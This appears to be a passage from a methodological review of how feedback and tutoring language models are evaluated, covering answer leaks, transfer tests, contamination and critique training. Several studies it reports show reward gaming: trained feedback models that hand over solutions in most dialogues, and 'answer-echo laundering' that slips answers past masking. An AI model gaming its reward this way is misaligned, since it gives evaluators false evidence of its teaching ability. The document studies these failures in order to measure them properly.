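Hou and colleagues emphasise that, across four benchmarks, solvers with only the hint scored 24 to 44 points lower than solvers with both the hint and the image. That gap mainly shows that the image matters. Comparing how much the hint adds with and without the image is more informative. For GPT-5 Nano, the hint added 3.75 points in both cases. For Gemini, it added 4.5 points without the image and 7.7 with it.

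This doesn't prove that a clue in the text produced the gain. The hint may have helped on different questions in the two cases, and without the image there were about three times as many errors to fix. A hint can also describe the photograph, which is legitimate help from a model that has seen it. But the result is less reassuring than the 24-point gap makes it seem, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a hint can carry a mild cue.

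The third test is the most persuasive. It uses only the questions that the hint writer got wrong when it answered them directly. If its hints passed on its own answers, the solver should choose those wrong options more often with the hint than without it. This did not happen in any of the 12 combinations of solver and benchmark. On A-OKVQA, adding the hint reduced how often Gemini chose the hint writer's wrong option from 24% to 20% and raised Gemini's accuracy on these questions from 60% to 70%.

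When the feedback model sees the answer key, an experimenter could adapt this test by giving the model a wrong key for some questions. If the solver then switches to the planted answer more often than in a control without the planted key, the feedback is leaking the key, whatever form the leak takes.

A control that swaps hints between questions can't detect leaks. When Hou and colleagues had the hint writer describe a different image, its hints no longer helped, but hints that stated the answer would also stop helping if they came from a different question.

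### Comparing leak rates

| Source | Detector | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Tonga and colleagues | Exact matching | Answer quoted in hints for 0.06–8.3% of questions |
| Cupiał and colleagues | Judging model | Leaks in at most 5% of messages |
| Furuhashi and colleagues | Human readers | Answer given away indirectly in 13% of messages |
| Hou and colleagues | Human readers | No answers revealed in 100 hints from the trained writer |

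These rates can't rank the feedback models because the detectors looked for different things. The highest rate comes from readers who counted ruling out a wrong option as a leak, on multiple-choice questions, where that is easy to do. Small samples can also miss leaks. Finding none in 100 hints is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. For Hou and colleagues, even a 3% rate would be less than the smallest gain on A-OKVQA.

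A rate per message can also be misleading when the solver gets feedback several times, since one leak is enough to give it the answer. With ten attempts there are up to nine messages. If each has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37

If the judge finds leaks in 5% of messages and leaks are independent, 37% of full-length episodes, which have nine messages, would contain a leak. If the judge missed half of the leaks, the true rate per message would be 10% and the share of episodes would be 61%. Leaks are unlikely to be independent, because some answers are easier to give away than others. With an average of 5% per message, the share of nine-message episodes with a leak could be anywhere from 5%, if every message in a few episodes leaked, to 45%, if no episode had more than one leak. Questions that the solver keeps failing get the most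 messages and therefore the most chances to leak.

### What changes when the feedback model sees the answer

Cupiał and colleagues also directly measured the effect of showing the feedback model the answer. They tested every pairing of four Gemma-4 models as solver and feedback model, with up to five earlier turns in the prompt. The table gives the share of questions solved at or before each attempt, averaged over the ten attempts. On programming tasks, the feedback model saw a reference program instead of an answer.

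| Task | Without access | With access |
|---|---|---|
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 15.1% | 33.1% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 42.8% | 47.5% |
| ARC-AGI1 (grid puzzles) | 30.3% | 32.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 55.6% |

After all ten attempts, accuracy on Linguini was 19.5% without access and 46.3% with it. The increase on the grid puzzles was much smaller, from 36.2% to 40.8%.

Cupiał and colleagues think that access to the right answer helps when the feedback model could not easily work out the correction without it. A feedback model that has the answer can compare it with the solver's and find which part is wrong. Linguini fits this explanation. In their larger experiment, with thirteen models, average accuracy on first attempts was only 3.7%, so most feedback models could not have solved the puzzles themselves.

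Even a leak rate of 5% per message doesn't rule out copying as the explanation for the rise in accuracy. Without access, 80.5% of the puzzles remained unsolved after ten attempts. If 37% of those had received a leak and the solver had copied it each time, accuracy would have risen by about 30 points, slightly more than the actual rise of 26.8. This is a worst case, because it uses the highest leak rate in the audit and assumes that every leak worked. The audit also covered only one of the four solvers.

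The results on mathematics suggest that leaks were not the whole explanation. The judge also flagged at most 5% of messages in mathematics, where a final answer is at least as easy to copy, yet access to the answers raised the average by only 4.7 points. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to check every message in every successful Linguini episode for leaks.

Giving the feedback model more of the answer key doesn't necessarily improve its advice. On olympiad mathematics, access to a full worked solution gave an average of 47.1%, no better than access to the final answer alone. The solver may have made its mistake while using a different method from the reference solution, which then does little to help locate the error.

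Solvers don't always copy an answer they receive. Hou and colleagues replaced the hint with a small model's answer and its confidence in that answer. The small model was right on 85.8% of the questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 78.3%, so copying every answer would have raised Haiku's score by 7.5 points. Instead, its score fell to 75.0%, because Haiku corrected a quarter of its errors but changed 11% of its right answers to wrong ones. Counting the messages that leak an answer therefore doesn't measure how many points the leaks added.

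### What to do about leaks

Withholding the answer key from the feedback model is the simplest remedy, and the right one for claims about deployment. It prevents direct leaks as long as any test results or other reports computed from the key are also withheld, or would be available to real users. It doesn't help if the model memorised the benchmark's answers during training. That case requires a test on new questions. Researchers also can't withhold the key when they are studying a tutor that knows the answer.

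When a leak detector flags a feedback message, the experimenter can ask the feedback model for a new one. This keeps every question in the experiment, but the new messages can still leak answers in ways that the detector misses. A feedback model told to remove "$54" may write "subtract $6 from $60" instead. A different detector or a human reader should check a sample of the replacements.

Dropping the flagged items is common but can bias the result. Suppose a solver has given 100 wrong answers, half to easier questions and half to harder ones. Feedback without leaks would correct 60% of the easier ones and 20% of the harder ones, or 40 in all. Now suppose that 20 of the messages on harder questions leak and the solver copies the answer each time. It still corrects 30 easier questions and 6 of the 30 harder ones without leaks. The treatment of the other 20 determines the correction rate:

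| Treatment of the 20 leaks | Correction rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as corrections | 56 of 100 (56%) |
| Drop them | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| Count them as failures | 36 of 100 (36%) |
| Replace them with equally good feedback that doesn't leak | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Dropping the questions whose answers leaked still gives too high a rate, because they are mainly hard questions. If the retry control keeps them, the comparison favours feedback even more. Dropping them from both conditions makes the comparison fair, but the result then applies to an easier set of questions.

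Furuhashi and colleagues published results from before and after dropping the flagged messages. With all the data, students corrected 53.0% of their wrong answers at the next attempt after feedback that highlighted keywords, and 65.7% after a plain explanation. Without the flagged messages, the figures were 58.2% and 64.2%, and the disadvantage of highlighted keywords was no longer statistically significant. The disadvantage of messages covering every logical step also lost significance, but their correction rate barely changed, from 53.2% to 52.9%, so the smaller sample probably contributed to that loss.

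Surprisingly, correction rates didn't fall more. The published figures imply that students corrected about 51% of their answers after flagged messages and 54% after the rest. Perhaps the students didn't notice the giveaways, or perhaps the giveaways were concentrated on difficult questions, in which case dropping them left an easier set of questions. Furuhashi and colleagues accept that dropping messages could introduce selection bias but consider its practical effect limited, since the plain explanation came out best with or without the dropped messages.

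Counting every leaked correction as a failure avoids this bias because all the questions stay in the data. This underestimates the feedback's effect, since the solver would have corrected some of those answers without the leak, while counting them as successes overestimates it. In the example, the two methods give 36% and 56%, and the rate without leaks is 40%. If feedback still beats the retry control when leaked corrections count as failures, the leaks the detector found can't explain the advantage. With several rounds of feedback, any correction that comes after a leak has to count as a failure, even if the message just before it was clean, because the solver may still have the leaked answer in its prompt.

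## Does the gain carry over to new questions?

Feedback can be free of leaked answers and still help with only one question. On the jacket question, the comment that the 10% applies to the reduced price may lead the solver from $52 to $54 without making it any better at the next question about discounts. An experimenter could test this by asking the solver what a $200 coat costs at 20% off, with a further 10% off the reduced price. The answer is $144, and a solver that still adds the percentages will answer $140. This is a near-transfer question, a new question that the same method solves but with a different answer, so a solver that just repeats $54 will get it wrong.

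### What a solver can keep

A solver's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed while it answers. Once an experimenter clears the conversation, the solver will handle the coat question as if it had never seen the jacket. Anything it has gained must therefore be in text that goes into its next prompt. "Knowledge" here means information in the context that helps on further questions. It could be the whole conversation, the solver's own working, or a rule stored outside the model. With k for the text that the solver keeps and q′ for the new question,

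transfer gain = P(right on q′ with k) − P(right on q′ without k)

Some of this gain may not come from feedback. The solver's unaided working on the jacket question is already an example of how to handle discounts, and may help with the coat question. This measurement therefore also needs a retry control, where k₀ is the text left over from an attempt without informative feedback. The gain due to feedback is then P(right on q′ with k) − P(right on q′ with k₀).

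Research on human learners has similar standards of evidence. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of AI tutors, puts transfer or delayed retention at the top of its five levels of evidence. Testing delayed retention is of little use for a solver with fixed weights, because stored text doesn't degrade over time.

Training can produce another kind of transfer. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a model trained to use feedback on mathematics also improved more over several turns of feedback on programming, although its first answers were no better than before. The model carried over a skill at using feedback, and gaining that skill required changing its weights.

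### Retesting the same question

A feedback model trained on the solver's success shows what goes wrong when the test repeats the question. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7B model to tutor Llama-3.1-8B, their solver, in mathematics. After each dialogue the solver tried the same problem again several times, with the tutor's words still in its prompt. The reward for this method, known as TutorRL, was

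reward = share of final answers that are right − λ if a judging model rejects the dialogue

The judges rejected dialogues that leaked the answer or gave unhelpful guidance. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. On 500 problems outside the training set, the results were:

| Feedback model | Rise in solver's accuracy (points) | Dialogues that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
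| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty for leaking, the feedback model learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten dialogues. A small penalty removed most of the leaks and reduced the gain by only 5.3 points, so most of the gain did not depend on leaking. But even the 21.2-point gain at the highest penalty may only reflect help with the problem being discussed. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper measure of learning would test later whether the gain transfers to new problems.

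### Testing a new question with the feedback hidden

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, kept the same solver and changed the test. Their procedure, called Eduardo, has four steps:

1. The solver answers the new question 16 times with nothing else in its prompt. The share of right answers is p_pre.
2. The solver and the feedback model discuss the original question for up to 22 turns. The feedback model sees neither the reference solution nor the new question.
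3. A program replaces each of the feedback model's messages with "(hidden)" and leaves the solver's own messages in place.
4. The solver answers the new question 16 times with this transcript in its prompt. The share of right answers is p_post.

The measured gain is

(p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre) if accuracy rises, and p_post − p_pre if it doesn't

This is the normalized gain from the section on corrections and losses, except that a drop in accuracy is not divided by the room for improvement, which avoids huge negative scores. A solver that goes from 4 right answers in 16 to 10 scores 0.375/0.75 = 0.5, while one that drops from 4 to 2 scores −0.125.

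The uneven treatment biases the score slightly upward, because random increases in accuracy count for more than random decreases. If true accuracy stayed at 50% and p_pre were measured exactly, a useless dialogue would score about +0.05 on average. At 25%, which is closer to the typical question in this experiment, it would score about +0.01. This bias is too small to explain the gains below, which are mostly around 0.2.

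Once the feedback is hidden, it can help only through what the solver wrote in response. If the solver wrote "the second discount applies to $60, not $80", that line is still there and may help with the coat, but if it wrote only "OK, $54", little of use remains. The solver may not have thought of the line itself, however. During development, Macina and colleagues saw feedback models tell the solver the answer and ask it to repeat it, so the answer was still visible after the feedback was masked. They call this "answer-echo laundering", and their final reward penalises feedback that dictates what the solver should write.

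### How they made the question pairs

The original questions came from BigMath, a large collection of mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each one with new numbers or a new story, keeping the same solution steps, and gave an answer. It then solved the variant again in a fresh context, and the researchers kept the variant only if the two answers matched. They also had the solver attempt each version 16 times. They rejected a variant if the solver got it right more than 75% of the time, or if the solver's accuracy on the two versions differed by more than 37.5 percentage points.

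This produced valid variants for 9,876 of 10,000 training questions and 494 of 500 test questions. The published set has only 8,671 pairs, apparently because it leaves out questions that the solver always failed or nearly always solved. In the training part, the solver's average accuracy was 28.9% on the originals and 28.0% on the variants.

The pairs are therefore well matched on average but less so individually, with a correlation of about 0.65 between the two accuracies. Gemini also both wrote and checked the variants, so a misreading it made twice would pass the check.

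Another difficulty is that a variant with a different final answer can still share intermediate results with the original. In one printed pair, the original asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 and the variant asks for that of 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, but both numbers have the factors 7, 11, 13 and 17, so a solver that keeps its factorisation of the first number has already found most of the prime factors of the second.

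### Why the transfer test did not stop telling

Macina and colleagues tested whether a feedback model stops giving away solutions once doing so no longer earns a reward. They trained a 4B feedback model with their full method and then with one part removed at a time. In the full method, a judging model applies two rules: everything the feedback model says must be correct, and it must not give away the solution. If the feedback breaks either rule, a fixed penalty replaces the reward.

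| Training method | Gain on new question | Gain on original question | Solution handed over | Preferred to a human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 0.37 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two rules | 0.23 | 0.38 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the feedback | 0.24 | 0.39 | 13% | 65% |
| Without the new question | 0.23 | 0.40 | 47% | 56% |

The last column comes from a separate scoring model, which compared the feedback model's next message with a human teacher's at the same point in 500 recorded dialogues.

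Without the two rules, the feedback model gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, about twice as often as with them, yet the gain on new questions was practically the same. The 95% intervals, 0.20 to 0.27 and 0.21 to 0.29, overlap almost entirely. Macina and colleagues explain that the transfer test removes the reward for giving away the solution but doesn't penalize it, so training doesn't push the model to stop. A solver can write out a solution it was given and use it as a model for the next question, much as it could with one it had worked out itself. So we can't tell from the gain alone whether the feedback model guided the solver or told it what to do.

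Under the training rule, "handed over" also covers naming the key method before the solver has tried anything, and leaving the solver only arithmetic to do. The 13% in the third row is unreliable because 27% of that model's messages reached the solver empty after its private reasoning used up the token limit, and an empty message can't reveal anything. Each row is a single training run of one model size, so the smaller differences between rows may not hold up.

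### How much came from the solver's own attempts

The experiment has no condition in which the solver works through the original question with an uninformative partner, but the untrained 4B feedback model can serve as a substitute. It exceeded its token limit so often that 70% of its messages were empty, yet the solver still gained 0.10 on new questions. If the solver gains about that much with little help, around 0.15 of the 0.25 gain with the trained model came from the feedback. This estimate is rough because the other 30% of messages may have helped and many of the dialogues were cut short.

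Two older 7B feedback models revealed the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues, and the solver still gained 0.13 and 0.14. With the competent feedback models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gained between 0.19 and 0.29. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the solver's own attempts and that the gain is a poor way to rank feedback models. Training their 27B model did raise the gain from 0.22 to 0.29, which is probably a real improvement with this solver. In a comparison with human teachers, training raised the same model's score from 82% to 89% on one set of dialogues but lowered it from 84% to 82% on another.

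Gains on the original question were much larger. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the solver gained 0.41 on the original and 0.21 on the variant, so retesting only the original would have shown about twice the gain that carried over. The 93% and 83% above are for Qwen2.5-7B and the TutorRL model trained from it, respectively. TutorRL training raised the gain on the original question from 0.18 to 0.22, while the gain on new questions barely changed, from 0.14 to 0.13. The intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect from a reward based on retesting the same question.

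### Corrections from half of the trials

Feedback can also carry over to new questions as stored rules. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about a table of 159 records of cancer drug trials. Some questions need a value that the table doesn't hold, such as a drug's class when the table gives only its name. When an expert corrects such a value, the system writes a short program that reproduces the correction, and reuses that program on later questions of the same kind.

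The researchers used 299 questions for feedback and kept 1,201 for the test. On the test questions, the share of individual values that were right rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. But the two sets of questions drew on the same trials, so the system might simply have stored the right value for each trial. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials and scored the values from the other half:

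| Corrections used | Values right in the other half of the trials |
|---|---|
| None | 84.1% |
| From half of the trials | 90.5% |
| From all the trials | 91.9% |

Most of the improvement, 6.4 of 7.8 points, remained on trials for which the system had seen no corrections, so it had learned something more general than the corrected values. It may have learned a list that maps each drug name to its class, which would work on both halves because different trials often test the same drug. Such a list is a good thing to learn when the task is to identify drug classes.

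Part of the gain came from learning the answer key's wording. The main score, F1, combines the share of returned values that are right with the share of reference values that the system finds. F1 rose by 7.0 points when the grading program accepted equivalent labels, and by 15.0 points when it required an exact match. Scores on the dosing schedule questions improved most, from 21.0% to 93.1%. Two of the four rival systems had scored zero on these questions, so the key probably follows a convention that is hard to guess without examples.

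Roy Choudhury and colleagues simulated the feedback by supplying the reference answers, and no clinician used the system. The experiment therefore shows that the system can keep and reuse correct feedback, but not that a feedback model or a busy doctor would supply corrections this good. The system also ran only once in each condition.

F1 fell from 100% to 5.9% on the 17 questions about anti-VEGF agents, drugs that block the growth of blood vessels, because the system reused a rule it had learned for a neighbouring family of questions. This lowered the overall average by only 1.3 points, so a reader who saw only the average would miss it. The system had checked its new programs, usually on corrections it had set aside, but those corrections came from the family where it learned the rule, so they could not show that the rule was wrong elsewhere. Across all the test questions, F1 rose on 176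 and fell on 33.

### When a model has memorised the benchmark

A feedback model that memorised the answer key in training can pass on answers even when the experimenter's records show that it was given no privileged information. The solver's memory can also distort the result. Feedback can't improve an answer the solver recalls straight away, and a hint that only triggers recall may appear to have taught the solver something. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that several partial clues together can reactivate a memory even when no single clue contains the question or the answer. A retry control won't remove this effect if only the real feedback contains the clues.

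Memorisation is easy to demonstrate in some recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models (models not yet trained as assistants) a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt. The paper counted a question as leaked only if its full text, any options and the reference answer all matched.

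| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ERNIE even reproduced a typing error, "examble", from a HumanEval problem. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. This scoring underestimates ability, as does counting every leaked correction as a failure. The probe finds only the questions that a model happens to write out word for word, so it can miss memorised ones, and a result of 0% doesn't show that a test is clean.

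*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives reason to distrust results on MATH-500 in particular, at least for the Qwen2.5 models. Several studies had found that training with random or incorrect rewards raised these models' scores on MATH-500 and two sets of competition problems, but seldom helped Llama models. The paper attributes this to contamination, meaning that the test questions were in Qwen's training data. Worthless feedback could look effective on a contaminated test for similar reasons.

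A model can also recall requirements that a task never stated. One task in a test of agents asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* had Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated possible hidden rules on 9 of 63, and the earlier Kimi K3 did so on 1 of 63. A feedback model with such memories would have the same advantage as the one that Yen and colleagues deliberately showed the hidden requirements, but its prompt would not show that advantage.

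### Fresh and altered questions

The usual remedy is to test on new questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* generates arithmetic problems of any length, which can't have been in any model's training data. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checked newly written questions by having Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guess missing details that can't be worked out from the rest of the question. All three guessed right far more often on older benchmarks than on the new questions. They sometimes guessed right on the new ones too, perhaps because of patterns in the answer options, so a right guess doesn't prove that a model memorized the question.

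Past exposure can still help a model on new questions. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways answers can reach a model, and argue that keeping a test private blocks only the most direct one. A model may have read the article a question is based on, or seen other questions with the same template, as with most word problems about discounts. A model with web access may also find the answer during the test, even if the question is new.

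For familiar templates, Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing a set of changes before scoring anything, such as new names, new numbers or an irrelevant extra clause, and reporting scores on both the original and the altered questions. They treat a difference larger than chance as evidence of exposure but not proof. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two agents on 89 programming tasks and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The agents may have relied on memory of the original tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

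A feedback experiment can partly avoid this problem by comparing gains instead of scores. Suppose feedback beats the retry control by 12 points on a public test and by 3 points on altered versions of the same questions. Harder questions would lower accuracy in both conditions, so difficulty alone is a less natural explanation for the smaller advantage. Difficulty could still explain it, because feedback may be less useful on harder questions. Matching the altered questions to the originals by the solver's accuracy without help makes that less likely.

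### What a transfer test can miss

If the experimenter chose original questions that the solver had just failed, comparing accuracy on those questions before feedback with accuracy on the variants after it would again let regression to the mean inflate the apparent gain. Macina and colleagues avoid this by measuring both accuracies on the variant. Even then, a variant that is far too hard or far too easy can't show whether feedback helps, because the solver will always fail it or always solve it, with or without feedback.

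Feedback can be useful even when the transfer gain is zero. If the solver misread the jacket's price as $90, the best possible comment is that the jacket costs $80. That comment corrects the answer but doesn't help with the coat question. Ye and Yin's feedback supplied missing time limits, which were just as specific. Transfer matters when someone claims that the solver learned a method or that the feedback model can teach one.

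Timing also limits what the test can show. Macina and colleagues tested the solver after a single dialogue, and their trained feedback model completely stopped asking it to work independently. Human teachers withdraw their help gradually because the benefits build up over many problems, but a feedback model judged after one problem gets no credit for doing so.

Near-transfer questions can also make a rule look more reliable than it is, because the rule works on all of them. Suppose the solver learns from the jacket question that discounts always apply one after another. It will get the $200 coat and similar variants right. But if another shop takes both the 20% and the 10% off the coat's original price, the correct total is $140, and the solver will answer $144. The clinical system made this kind of mistake with anti-VEGF agents. An experimenter can check for this by including questions that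 resemble the original but need a different method.

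## How much does feedback add beyond another attempt?

A developer who only wants more correct answers to the current questions may not care about transfer, but still needs to know how much feedback adds beyond another attempt. Cupiał and colleagues measured this with thirteen open models of 1 to 120 billion parameters. Each model served as both solver and feedback model, giving 169 pairs. Every pair worked on 512 olympiad mathematics problems (Omni-MATH), 512 programming problems (Codeforces), 300 Linguini language puzzles and 400 ARC-AGI1 grid puzzles.

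### Feedback against retries

The solver had up to ten attempts at each question and received feedback only on wrong answers. The feedback models did not see the answer key, apart from the reports on failed programs and grids. In the retry control, the solver saw its previous attempt and a request to revise it.

The table gives the share of questions solved within ten attempts, averaged over the thirteen solvers.

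| Task | Retries | Self-feedback | Average feedback model | Best feedback model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9% | 48.6% | 52.1% | 60.5% |
| Codeforces | 52.8% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 68.7% |
| Linguini | 12.0% | 12.6% | 14.4% | 21.6% |
| ARC-AGI1 | 18.2% | 26.9% | 27.8% | 33.2% |

Retries alone produced about half of the gain that solvers made with the best feedback model (43% to 56%, depending on the task).

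The last column overstates the benefit of feedback, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best feedback model for each solver after seeing the results. Even if all thirteen feedback models were equally good, the best could score up to about 4 points above the average by chance on 512 questions. The actual difference on Omni-MATH is 8.4 points, so at least half of it is probably real. Gemma4-26B was also the best choice for ten of the thirteen solvers, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The column for the average feedback model involves no such selection, and there feedback beats retries by 8.2 points on Omni-MATH and 2.4 on Linguini.

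Self-feedback's 4.7-point advantage over retries on Omni-MATH comes from four solvers (Gemma4-26B and three Qwen3.5 models), which scored 11 to 29 points higher with their own feedback than with retries. The other nine scored 1.7 points lower on average. The four also had unusually low scores on their first attempts. Qwen3.5-27B solved about 13%, half as many as the much smaller Gemma4-E2B, but ended at 72.5%. These models write long reasoning and the limit was 8,192 tokens, so many of their first answers may have been cut off. If so, self-feedback may have helped them mainly to finish their answers. For the other nine solvers, feedback from the best feedback model still beat retries by 14.3 points, so cut-off answers can't explain that model's advantage.

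The ARC-AGI1 row overstates the effect because solvers started from 6.6% in the retry control and 9.8% with self-feedback. Comparing gains instead of final scores reduces the advantage of self-feedback from 8.7 points to 5.5.

The control may also be too weak, because its solvers always saw their previous attempt. Verma found that small programming models did better with fresh samples than when shown their failed program. Ten fresh samples might therefore have beaten ten revisions here, in which case feedback would add less than the table suggests.

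The first attempt after feedback accounted for 31% to 58% of the total gain, and the first five accounted for 71% to 87%. In these runs, solvers and feedback models had access to only one earlier turn. In a separate test with four Gemma models, showing five turns instead of one raised average accuracy over the ten attempts by 9.4 points on Omni-MATH and 12.3 on Codeforces. On Codeforces, the increase was about 21 points when the feedback model was the better solver of the pair and about 5 points otherwise.

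### Does the solver or the feedback model matter more?

Cupiał and colleagues also measured how well the identity of one model in a pair predicts the pair's gain. The solver's identity accounted for 80% to 96% of the variation in gain between pairs, depending on the task, and the feedback model's identity for 1% to 13%. They conclude that a solver's ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck.

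The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because "gain" here means the total improvement from the first attempt to the tenth, including what the solver would have gained by retrying without feedback. Gains from retrying depend only on the solver, and they range from 7 points for Llama-1B to 50 for Qwen3.5-27B on Omni-MATH. Across the thirteen solvers, the gain from retries alone correlates at about 0.75 with the gain under the best feedback. So some of the solver's apparent influence reflects differences in how much solvers benefit from more attempts.

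The paper's own example has the same problem. On Linguini, GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma4-31B, at 13.7% against 9.5%, but finished behind it with feedback, at 25.4% against 36.8%. Cupiał and colleagues take this as a sign that using feedback is a separate skill from solving. But Gemma also overtook GPT-OSS in the retry control, where neither received feedback, finishing at 32.1% against 27.7%. GPT-OSS did slightly better with retries alone than with feedback from the average feedback model. To measure how well a solver uses feedback, the analysis would have to subtract that solver's gain from retries.

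For a developer who has already chosen a solver, the feedback model matters more than it appears from those percentages. The gap in final accuracy between a solver's best and worst feedback models averaged 9 to 16 points. Choosing the best and worst after seeing the results inflates this figure too, but it is still large.

### Do better solvers give better feedback?

How well a model solves problems itself only partly predicts how useful its feedback is. Cupiał and colleagues ranked the feedback models by their own first-attempt accuracy and compared this with how well each solver did with their help. The average rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.53 on Codeforces, 0.44 on Linguini, 0.33 on ARC-AGI1 and 0.21 on Omni-MATH. In 30% to 41% of comparisons between two feedback models, the one with lower first-attempt accuracy gave the more useful feedback.

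This is good evidence against choosing a feedback model by its benchmark score alone. It is weaker evidence that solving and advising are different abilities, because first-attempt accuracy seems to be a poor measure of solving here. Gemma4-26B, the best adviser for most solvers on Omni-MATH, answered only 24% of the problems correctly on its first attempt. With its own feedback, it solved 67% within ten attempts, more than all but two of the other models. The correlation on Omni-MATH may be low partly because some good models ran out of tokens.

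### Judging a critique by the correction

A benchmark can test whether a critique leads to a right answer. In *RealCritic*, Tang and colleagues call this closed-loop evaluation, because the critique feeds into a new solution whose correctness determines the score. An open-loop benchmark checks only the critic's verdict. *RealCritic* contains 2,093 solutions to mathematics and science questions, half of them right. A critic that approved everything would score about 50%, and *RealCritic* reports how far above that each model scores.

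However, the critic also writes the correction. One prompt asks it to review the solution step by step and then write a corrected version, so a model that can solve the question can score well even if its critique is useless. Readers can check for this using the paper's results, which include each model's accuracy when it answers the same questions alone.

| Model | Answers alone | Corrects another model's solution |
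|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |

Four of the six models would have scored higher by ignoring the solution they were given to criticise and answering the question themselves. On GSM8K, critics beat the 50% baseline by 35 to 44 points, but every model scored at least 89% on the same questions when answering them directly.

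Tang and colleagues recognised that a critic might skip the critique and just solve the problem. They had another model check for this, and 98 of the 100 cases that people reviewed followed the required format. This shows that the critique came before the correction, but it doesn't show that the correction depended on the critique. A better test would be to give the critique to a separate, fixed solver and compare the results with those from the same solver retrying without it.

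The benchmark also tests whether models can correct their own solutions. Five of the six lost accuracy, by 1.8 to 5.1 points on average, while o1-mini gained 3.3. Its largest gain was 24 points on College Math, where its first score was 20.1% and no other model scored below 40%. A reasoning model is unlikely to be that much worse at college mathematics, so o1-mini may have gained some of those points by fixing the format of its answers.

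### Training feedback models on the corrections they produce

Developers can also use corrections as a training signal. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own critiques with a method called SCRIT. They gave the model a correct reference solution while it wrote the critiques, because without one it tended to approve wrong solutions. The model then checked each correction, and they kept only the 342,000 of 665,000 critiques whose corrections passed. The trained model can critique solutions without a reference.

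On RealCritic's wrong solutions, training raised the share of right corrections from 39.7% to 50.0%. On the half-right set it raised the score from 57.7% to 62.1%, but almost two-thirds of that increase came from one of the eight tests, MMLU-STEM. On the model's own solutions the score rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%, still below the 64.0% that the same model scored without any revision in the original RealCritic experiment. The critic writes the correction here too, so training may have improved its ability to solve problems as well as to criticise.

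Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, avoided that problem by keeping the solver separate and fixed. Their method, CTRL, has the feedback model write several critiques of the same program. The solver revises the program after each critique, and the critique earns R = 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Training then uses

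A = (R − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R over the critiques of that program. This has a useful side effect. Each critique gives the solver one more attempt at the same program, so whatever the extra attempt is worth raises the whole group and drops out of the comparison. Luck does not drop out, since a solver can succeed after a bad critique.

Here are the results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the solver. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

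| Feedback | Final accuracy | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.9% | – | – |
| Raw test output | 9.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Self-feedback | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Self-feedback based on test output | 11.8% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| CTRL | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.8% |

CTRL's advantage over GPT-4o came entirely from breaking fewer correct programs. It fixed about as many wrong ones, so a score based only on fixes would have missed the advantage. Comparing the second and fourth rows shows that the same solver did better when the model first turned test output into a written critique than when it received the output itself.

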